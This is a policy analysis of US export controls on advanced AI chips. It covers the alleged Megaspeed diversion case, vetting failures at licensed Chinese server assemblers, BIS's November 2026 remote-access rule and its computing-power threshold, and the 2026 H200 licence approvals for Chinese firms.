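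- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US officials visit the company with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department later takes over the criminal investigation.
- November 2026: BIS adds Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List.

Shipments of Nvidia chips to Speedmatrix reportedly continued for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Investigators sometimes let suspicious trade continue so they can follow it, but neither department has said publicly that this happened here.

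The size of the purchases and the financial link to Alibaba are well documented, but the evidence that chips went to China is weaker. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of them did, and Indonesian police reportedly found server racks with missing GPUs at a Megaspeed subsidiary. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* also mentions a report of restricted chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to the company. The contracts Reuters saw don't show whether any hardware reached China or who used the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the equipment had left his country, although its trade ministry was still investigating.

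Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, and it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that its listing is a mistake. US authorities have not announced any charges against Megaspeed. BIS can list a company because of a risk, without proving a crime.

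The listing may also add less than it seems to. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, said it would have no effect because BIS had not attached a foreign direct product rule to it (HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026)). That seems too strong for AI chips, since BIS already claims authority over them worldwide under a separate rule. Days earlier, BIS had also extended its licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where all seven companies are located, so the main change for AI chips is that officials will now presume a licence should be denied.

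### Two licensed companies with empty offices

Megaspeed bought its chips in countries where BIS did not then require a licence for each sale. Maginfra and New Matrix went through the licensing process, and in 2026 BIS approved both to assemble H200s into servers for other Chinese customers.

New York Times reporters could find neither New Matrix nor Maginfra at its listed address. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of their investigation, describes New Matrix's Beijing office as an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's managers had no record of the company, which was 17 months old. When BIS approved it, it was registered at the same compound as thousands of other companies. Maginfra's office contained some chairs and empty desks, and people who worked on the same floor had never seen anyone use it.

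An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, because many real businesses register at an address where nobody works. But these two companies had permission to assemble AI servers, which takes a factory and staff, so BIS and Nvidia should at least know where the work would happen.

The ownership records are more troubling. Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that BIS blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. Analysts also believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, with which it shares staff and patents. None of this shows that a blacklisted company owns half of either firm, so the Affiliates Rule might not have covered them even if it had been in force.

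Maginfra did not respond to the newspaper, and the story includes no reply from New Matrix. According to The Insider's account of the *NYT* story, BIS said it carefully reviews every application, and Nvidia said the sales support American jobs. Neither BIS nor Nvidia explained in these replies what checks it had made on the two companies.

The reporters found New Matrix's links to Wise Road with the help of WireScreen, a commercial database of Chinese companies. BIS and Nvidia could have used the same database. They either missed the links or knew about them and decided the sale could go ahead.

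### The seller also wants the sale

A company that vets its own customers loses money when it turns one away. Take a $100 million sale at Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. The seller makes $75 million before other costs. The maximum civil penalty under ECRA for a sale of that size is twice its value, or $200 million. On money alone, refusing the sale makes sense only if the chance of paying the full penalty is higher than

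75 ÷ 200 = 37.5%.

This leaves out prison sentences, damage to the seller's reputation and the loss of its right to export, all of which should make the seller more careful. It also assumes that the seller has no other customer for the chips. When supply is short, Nvidia can sell them to someone else, so it loses little by refusing a buyer it has doubts about. A reseller with one big customer has much more to lose by refusing.

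Employees may also have their own reasons to ignore warning signs. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. If the allegations are true, a compliance department would have been investigating a deal that the executive wanted to hide.

CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client, Megaspeed, and made a "robust effort" to prevent leaks. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a personal relationship with Alice Huang. He returned 11 days after resigning. Some US officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. Beijing denies this, and investigators have not established it. A chief executive's friendship with a customer can make it harder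 for junior staff to question that customer, but there is no public evidence that this affected Nvidia's vetting. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that lawmakers have pressed the head of BIS on the same question.

Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee its export compliance. It says its policy is to comply with the restrictions and strictly follow the government's lists. Following those lists would not have stopped a sale to Megaspeed before November 2026, and the law also requires sellers to investigate red flags.

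Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to check customers more thoroughly in high-risk cases, using databases such as WireScreen to search for hidden owners. The seller would then upload a standard form to BIS, confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags. This process could have drawn attention to New Matrix, but it might have missed the most revealing fact about Megaspeed, because the proposed file doesn't include a question about who is paying for the chips. The customer's financial statements might show this, but asking directly would be better.

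Another proposal is to have independent auditors check the vetting. An exporter would need a report from an approved auditor or database company for any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in 12 months. BIS would automatically compare these reports with licences and shipping records to find large customers with no report, or reports that named the wrong site. This would make it harder for a seller to skip the checks, but it would not help much if the seller recorded a false customer in all the documents.

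Avellar and Grunewald rate both proposals as only moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer could still hide behind a complex set of companies. They base these ratings on judgement rather than tests. BIS would also have to set up an accreditation system for auditors and find staff to read every high-risk report. If exporters could choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient too, so BIS would probably need to assign auditors or ban those that missed obvious problems.

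## Can a licence reach computing power that is rented and never shipped?

A company can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese developer that could not import H100s could rent them in a data centre abroad, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. INF Tech had this kind of arrangement for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

BIS had given companies good reason to think this kind of remote access was legal. It had long advised that a firm selling computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On that view, shipping the server to Malaysia was an export, but letting someone in Shanghai log on to it was not.

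According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. American cloud companies also build data centres there, so the imports don't show how much of the computing capacity Chinese customers rented.

One argument for allowing such rentals is that the chips stay out of China and the operator can cut a customer off, which no one can do once the hardware is there. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained. BIS argues that advanced models could help restricted countries develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage, wherever the chips are.

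BIS filed a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

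### What triggers the licence requirement

The rule works mainly through the supply of hardware. A seller needs a licence when all of these are true:

1. It is exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. The goods are going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
3. The seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.
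4. That access is for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country.

Officials judge applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the need for a licence either. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are often exempt from US export rules, but according to Morrison Foerster, sellers can't rely on that exemption if they know of a prohibited use.

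The threshold depends on how much computing power restricted customers can use, not on the size of the shipment. If a data centre already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, a supplier needs a licence to send it one more server, even if that server is for a local hospital. Operators therefore have a strong reason to limit their Chinese business, because exceeding the threshold puts their whole supply of American chips at risk.

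### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips.

A data centre can therefore provide 757 of them without exceeding it. National Law Review worked out the equivalent for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
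| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small installation by industry standards. At 700 watts each, 758 H200s draw about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to pay particular attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice this much computing power each year without a licence.

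BIS says it set the threshold at a level that can support the training or running of advanced models. For training, 758 H100s are rather few. Their combined peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If they sustained 40% of that, they would perform roughly 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report the training of models that used more than 10^26 operations, which would take these chips more than ten years. They could still train smaller models, adapt existing ones or serve many users. A low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to assemble a big cluster from many small contracts.

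TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, even though the first customer gets about 45 times as much computing.

### Two data centres, two tests

Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt has 10,000 H200s and rents 600 of them to a company in Shanghai. The rented chips total 9.5 million TPP, so the data centre's suppliers need no licence under the new rule. The operator then connects the site to another in Warsaw, where the same company rents 200 more. If the two sites count as "linked data centres", the company's rentals total 800 chips and 12.7 million TPP, and suppliers to either site need a licence.

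A digital connection is enough to link data centres, which then share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they provide to restricted customers separate from the rest.

Suppose a smaller data centre in Osaka has 700 H200s and rents 400 of them to the Shanghai company. The rented chips total only 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold. But they provide 57% of the site's computing power, and BIS counts any customer with more than 50% as the main remote user, so the seller needs a licence under the 2023 headquarters rule.

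The smaller data centre, in Osaka, may well have more trouble getting a licence. Applications under the new rule get case-by-case review, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says direct sales to companies based in restricted countries still generally face a presumption of denial. If officials apply that presumption to the Osaka data centre, it will face a stricter review for 400 rented chips than the Frankfurt operator does for 800.

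Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia's limit roughly matches the 50% test but is far looser than the new threshold. The Frankfurt data centre could meet it while renting 4,900 H200s to Chinese customers, totalling about 78 million TPP.

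### Whose use counts?

Many data centres have several Chinese customers. If two of them rent 400 H100s each, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that BIS adds their computing power together. But Katten describes the threshold in terms of a single company and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. The safer approach for an operator is to add up the computing power rented by all its restricted customers.

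The rule also covers indirect customers. Suppose a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H200s in Tokyo and trains a model for a client in Shenzhen. The data centre's only customer is Singaporean, but a supplier that knows about the Shenzhen client needs a licence to supply the data centre. The same applies if the Singaporean company takes part in the training or provides the model to a Chinese company.

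The licence requirement depends on where a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is located, but sellers are also expected to find out whether the data centre checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using spin-offs and restructurings to avoid the rule. A 30% Chinese stake in a Singaporean start-up would not by itself make the start-up a restricted customer, but the seller would need to know about it.

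A customer could still divide its business among unrelated operators. It could rent 700 H100s from each of five data centres and use 3,500 in total without any centre exceeding the threshold. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would work much better for running finished models. If the customer joined the sites into one system, BIS might treat them as linked, though the operators might not know about one another.

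As a partial remedy, BIS can tell a company individually that it needs a licence for particular goods or customers, but it would first have to notice the pattern.

### Operators that already have the chips

A data centre operator may buy chips to serve local customers and take on a Chinese tenant a year later. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country, so whoever has the chips must get a licence before exceeding the threshold, even if they bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

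When a supplier ships chips without a licence, it must warn the recipient about this duty. Katten says the notice must be in writing and mention BIS's guidance on vetting customers. The notice makes it harder for the operator to claim later that it didn't know about the duty, but it gives BIS no information about who is using the chips.

Operators that were above the threshold before the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they will, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new Nvidia chips would be a serious punishment for an operator that plans to expand, but would matter less to one that has all the chips it wants, at least until it needs replacements.

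The rule makes no exception for American cloud companies. An American-owned data centre in Johor can import H200s without a licence under the separate rules for Malaysia, but not if its supplier knows the data centre will rent 800 of them to a company in Shanghai.

### When a data centre will not answer

To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, a seller has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or is "unable to provide" enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew. The seller can then go ahead without a licence only after resolving the problem.

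This goes further than the ordinary duty to investigate red flags, because the seller might have no other reason to suspect the data centre. BIS also doesn't distinguish between an operator that refuses to answer and one that can't, for example because of a confidentiality clause or a privacy law.

The presumption should discourage sellers from choosing customers that tell them nothing. It may do less against an operator that gives false answers, since the seller then has a complete file and no obvious warning sign. Its effect depends largely on how closely BIS examines these files. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the vetting as layered, because the supplier checks on a data centre that is supposed to check its own customers. A mistake or lie by the data centre can therefore mislead everyone who relies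 on its checks.

### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese social media and shopping companies also rent chips abroad to choose which videos or products to show their users. BIS exempts this use if the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it has made.

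A system that generates text, images, video, software or other new content doesn't qualify for the exemption. A shopping site that uses its rented chips to rank shoes loses the exemption if it also uses the chips to write descriptions of the shoes.

BIS reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same GPUs can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator may be able to use its records to distinguish these tasks, but a supplier usually can't, and the report depends on what the customer says it is doing.

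Operators also have a more immediate problem because the regulation conflicts with BIS's preamble. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but Katten points out that, under the preamble, data centres already serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The binding text should prevail, and BIS has published instructions for claiming the exclusions, but Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

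### A licence for every destination in five countries

The new rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. This requirement applies regardless of the 12-million threshold or the intended use. A Thai university with no Chinese connections may need a licence for a single H200 server, although a few exceptions remain, including the one for manufacturing.

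Officials review these applications case by case, considering the effect on US security, the quality of the country's export controls, and its co-operation with BIS on enforcement. An honest buyer in Brazil may have to wait longer, or be refused, because of its government's record. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

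Companies based in the United States, and their foreign subsidiaries, don't need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report must list the products and quantities, the parties' ultimate parent companies, the final destination and any additional end users, according to National Law Review.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so an exporter that ships chips on Monday 30 November has to report them the next day.

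These reports show BIS where American companies are sending chips, but they describe the shipment, and a data centre's tenants can change a week later. BIS would learn more from regular reports on large tenants, like those it had planned for data centres with VEU status.

BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. This threat could matter as much as the licensing itself. The Malaysian government, for example, can inspect a data centre in Johor whenever its laws allow, but BIS usually needs that government's co-operation to do so.

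### Does BIS have the legal power?

BIS has the strongest legal authority when it regulates new sales. ECRA allows it to control exports, and export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. If a seller in Texas needs a licence because its chips will serve a company in Shanghai, the licence still covers an export of chips.

The case is harder when a German operator already has the chips and signs a new Chinese customer, because the chips don't cross a border or change hands. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use. This argument is reasonable, but it brings BIS close to regulating a service that one foreign company sells to another. WilmerHale thinks the rule appears to expand BIS's authority and doubts that ECRA clearly supports all of it.

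The 90-day deadline for existing contracts looks even weaker. An operator that carries on as before has not exported anything or changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale could not find a specific prohibition in the rule that the required licence would lift. BIS can probably still refuse the operator future chips, which may be why it threatens export restrictions rather than fines.

Companies are also likely to dispute BIS's claim that, since 2023, the headquarters rule has covered data centres used mainly by a Chinese company. BIS encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Those claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's old advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. In May 2026, BIS had also let "bona fide" operators continue if they otherwise complied with the regulations.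 That condition gives BIS some basis for arguing that it never approved these arrangements, but an operator could fairly say that it had no clear warning.

Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to the remote use of controlled technology, including through cloud services. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, took the vote to mean that geography no longer limited US controls, but the bill has not become law. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

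BIS had asked for the bill, and opponents of the rule can argue that it would not have done so if it already had the power. The government can reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have. The bill's large majority in the House shows the policy is popular there, but a court would have to decide what the existing statute allows.

### Chips inside the United States

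The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. Under this rule, renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company requires a licence if the chips are in Frankfurt but not if they are in Texas. This makes some sense, since US investigators can demand an American operator's records and courts can order it to cut off a customer, though the operator still has to know who the customer is.

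An earlier proposal dealt with that problem. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule. It would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and to report those that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

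The department had not finalised the proposal when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked the Biden order behind the reports on AI training, though his own 2021 order on identity checks was separate. The proposal would not have required a licence to rent chips, but it would have given the government information about part of the market that the November 2026 rule leaves out.

### The first effects in Southeast Asia

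Landlords began cutting ties with Megaspeed before the rule existed. Bridge Data Centres removed the company from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after the US investigation began. American banks that had lent money for one of the sites then tightened their loan terms.

DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company that began as the overseas arm of China's GDS, followed in November. According to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*, it started telling its lenders on the 24th that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity, more than 30 times the power that 758 H200s draw.

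The lease was cancelled most immediately because Speedmatrix was blacklisted, so the cancellation is not clear evidence that the new rule works. DayOne did promise to end the relationship within 90 days, the same period the rule gives existing operators. It also had a financial motive, because its plans to list its shares in the United States were on hold and investors wanted it to drop all links to Megaspeed.

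Malaysia's government told the country's data centres to turn away all seven companies on the blacklist, whether they wanted space, hosting or other services. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), a property consultant in Johor says investors have become more selective but have not fled. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so even a modest slowdown would be noticeable.

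Local builders may not suffer much. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expects demand to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Another bank, RHB, expects chip orders for projects already under way to stay largely intact for six to 12 months. Both forecasts date from the week the rule took effect, when operators still had most of their 90 days to apply for licences, drop Chinese customers or reduce the capacity they rent to them.

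## What happened when licences for China were opened in 2026?

The H200 sales to China are the best-documented test of chip licensing so far. BIS normally keeps licence records confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's tables of applications to sell AI chips to China. The tables cover the period from December 2025, when President Trump announced he would allow the sales, to 11 May 2026.

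### What BIS approved

In that period companies applied to export 3,444,160 chips to China. BIS approved 21 applications covering 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on a local news site. The licences covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The figures for individual buyers come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

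| Buyer, with subsidiaries | From Nvidia | From AMD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a short-video company | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |

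That leaves about 283,000 approved chips for other buyers. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that the online retailer JD.com was one of these buyers and that each licence allowed up to 75,000 chips.

The January rule contains no such ceiling, so officials seem to have added it when they wrote the individual licences. ByteDance and Tencent each got twice the ceiling by buying from both American suppliers. Even so, the ceiling kept sales well below the rule's 50% cap, which Saif Khan estimates would have allowed about two million chips into China.

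A buyer can do a lot with 75,000 H200s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach 10^26 operations, the Biden administration's old reporting threshold for training runs, in

10^26 ÷ (75,000 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 million seconds,

which is about 39 days.

Eastland and Ford report that BIS approved 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba, and the full requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD. But J News Network describes an application of 19 December 2025 in which Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Nvidia may have replaced that application with a smaller one. If it did, the total of 3.44 million counts some demand twice, and BIS approved more than a quarter of what companies actually wanted.

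The other three-quarters were not necessarily all refused, since BIS may still have been working on some applications in May. It did refuse some. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that a spokesperson told CNBC the agency had given Congress details of both approved and rejected applications.

Chinese companies' data centres in South-East Asia were the least likely to get licences. The easier review covered only exports from the United States to China and Macau (Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues, 2026, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*). Officials still applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere.

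### Two lists that reports confuse

The committee drew attention to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD because all four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, often called the 1260H list. Being on that list does not create a licence requirement, unlike being on BIS's separate Entity List.

Only Tencent, added in January 2025, was on the Pentagon's list throughout the period. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list, and named the three again in June, after the date of BIS's tables. It is fair to say that BIS approved chips for a designated military company in Tencent's case. For the other three, BIS had at most an early indication that they would be listed.

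Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* brings in a third list, the "Covered List", which it wrongly describes as another name for the Entity List and dates to 2021. The Covered List belongs to the Federal Communications Commission and deals with telecoms equipment. The Entity List is older, and Huawei has been on it since 2019.

### Approved, shipped, installed

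Some headlines also confused requests with approvals. The Business Times ran Dhar's New York Times story, *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, under a line stating that the Commerce Department had approved 3.4 million chips, although the story itself gave the right figures.

Even the smaller number is a poor measure of what reached China, because BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". Legis1, a news service covering Congress, called this the first official confirmation that shipments had begun.

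Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate. The company took $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. At the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported, this is

2,400,000,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips.

Eastland and Ford put those sales at 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and sales in the previous quarter at less than 1%. If total data-centre revenue was no higher in the earlier quarter, that quarter's sales add at most 40,000 chips. Nvidia therefore probably delivered between 90,000 and 130,000 H200s, or 10% to 15% of the chips that BIS had approved by May. The number could be lower, because Nvidia may have sold some of the chips inside more expensive systems. AMD gave no shipment figure in its response to the records.

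Nobody has published a count of the chips now running in Chinese data centres. Delivered chips still have to be installed in servers, which need a building and electricity. Nvidia's applications named companies that might install them, including the two whose offices reporters found empty.

Exporters often leave licences unused. In 2021 the same committee released records of 113 licences worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The Commerce Department replied that exporters use only about half of all licences, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, a Reuters story copied by Up News Info. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quoted BIS as adding that approvals alone could not show whether its policy was working. The argument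 was self-serving but sound, and it applies to the H200 too.

In 2021, licences generally lasted four years. If the H200 licences last that long, Nvidia could use any unused ones to start shipping again without a new application, unless BIS has revoked them.

### Why so few chips moved

For the first five months, the delay was mainly in Washington. Trump announced the sales on 8 December 2025, and the Commerce Department began sending applications to other departments for review that month, as The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China* reports. BIS published its conditions in January. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* links the long wait that followed to the loss of licensing staff and Kessler's wish to review nearly every application himself.

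Nvidia says the review and licensing took more than half a year, but BIS had approved some licences by 11 May, only 154 days after Trump's announcement. Nvidia was presumably also counting the time it took to meet the conditions after approval.

Those conditions, especially the customer lists and the American testing, were awkward for the buyers. According to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*, Chinese officials had raised security concerns about the H20 in 2025, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had published an article called "How Can We Trust You Nvidia". Sending the chips through the United States for a security check is unlikely to have reassured those officials.

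Beijing also had an approval process. In December 2025 China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s each company wanted and what for. The agencies considered allowing imports only to companies that also invested in Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* gives this account, based on reporting by The Information.

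Early in 2026, Reuters' sources said Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s. BIS's tables list only 225,000 Nvidia chips for the three companies. The larger number may refer to import permission from Beijing, since both the US and Chinese governments had to approve a sale and reports did not always make clear which one had done so.

In May, whatever Beijing had agreed to by then, it was telling its technology companies to wait. About ten of them had American approval, but none had received a chip. Jensen Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing to try to break the deadlock. China allowed some sales in the quarter to July, but according to Dhar it ultimately approved few purchases because it was wary of the arrangement and wanted to promote its own technology.

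China's competition regulator set terms in 2020 that require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had broken those terms. The Congressional Research Service reads this as pressure on Nvidia to supply more advanced chips, and thinks China may have used its complaints about the H20 in the same way. Beijing would be slow to approve the H200 whether it wanted to protect Huawei or was holding out for Blackwell chips, so the delay doesn't show which aim mattered more.

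Nvidia ended the sales itself. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those the US government had approved. Nvidia gave no reason. BIS had filed its remote-access rule the day before, and Huang had resigned the previous week. Stopping also made commercial sense, since Nvidia had to bear the 25% tariff and could use scarce production capacity for newer chips.

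American licensing therefore explains the lack of sales only until about May. After that, the main limits on the approved buyers were Beijing's permission and then Nvidia's decision. If Alibaba had been free to buy 75,000 chips, the ceiling at that number would have held it back.

### How short of computing power is China?

The effect of the controls depends heavily on how many AI chips China can make itself. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, estimated that SMIC would make 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors, or 70 for each Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* explains that the 200,000 figure is based on the assumption that SMIC's output had not grown since the year before.

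The ratio is only a rough guide to computing power, because it counts processors of very different strength as equal and leaves out other Chinese designs and the chips that China imported, smuggled in or rented abroad. Chinese production has probably risen since. By December 2025 Huawei had a better chip, the Ascend 910C, and its manufacturers were improving their yields, meaning the share of chips that work. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has put the yield at 30% at best, but that was a remark in a speech, not a measurement.

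Still, Moolenaar's numbers give a sense of scale. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved equal more than four years of Ascend output at the 2025 rate, but only about 6% of what American companies planned to deploy that year. The 90,000 to 130,000 that Nvidia probably delivered equal roughly half a year of Ascend output and less than 1% of the American total. An H200 is also more powerful than an Ascend chip. Sales that are small relative to American deployment can therefore add substantially to China's computing capacity.

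Chinese companies have acted as though good chips are scarce. After the November 2026 rule, the Beijing AI developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia and suspended talks on other deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, warned investors that the new restrictions would set back companies across China and could slow the next generation of models in the short term. Alibaba's wish for 950,000 chips also suggests scarcity, although a company that expects officials to cut its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

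Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, concluded after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened America's advantage. Their statement, published by the committee, covers controls on chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The two are hard to separate, because a refused licence hurts a Chinese buyer mostly when Chinese factories can't make enough good substitutes, and the equipment controls are mainly meant to stop them from doing so.

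A shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese companies from building capable models. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 thresholds. Tencent reportedly trained one of its large models on H20s. Licensing has probably limited how many models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve more than it has limited their ability to build a good model.

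### The argument over selling

Trump argued that selling the H200 to China would keep American companies ahead of Chinese chipmakers by cutting demand for Chinese chips. Officials appear to have concluded that selling the H200 while holding back Blackwell and later chips could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. Nvidia argued that sales to vetted commercial customers would support American jobs, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

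This argument has some merit. Many Chinese developers prefer CUDA, the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, and switching to Huawei means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. While they stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer outside programmers improving its software.

But an H200 takes business from Huawei only if Huawei could have supplied a chip instead. If customers already buy every chip Huawei can make, Chinese companies will use H200s in addition to Huawei's Ascend chips. China then gets more computing power and Huawei loses no revenue. The shortage of Chinese chips makes this quite likely, at least for now. Beijing can also protect Huawei's sales by letting companies import chips only if they also buy Chinese ones.

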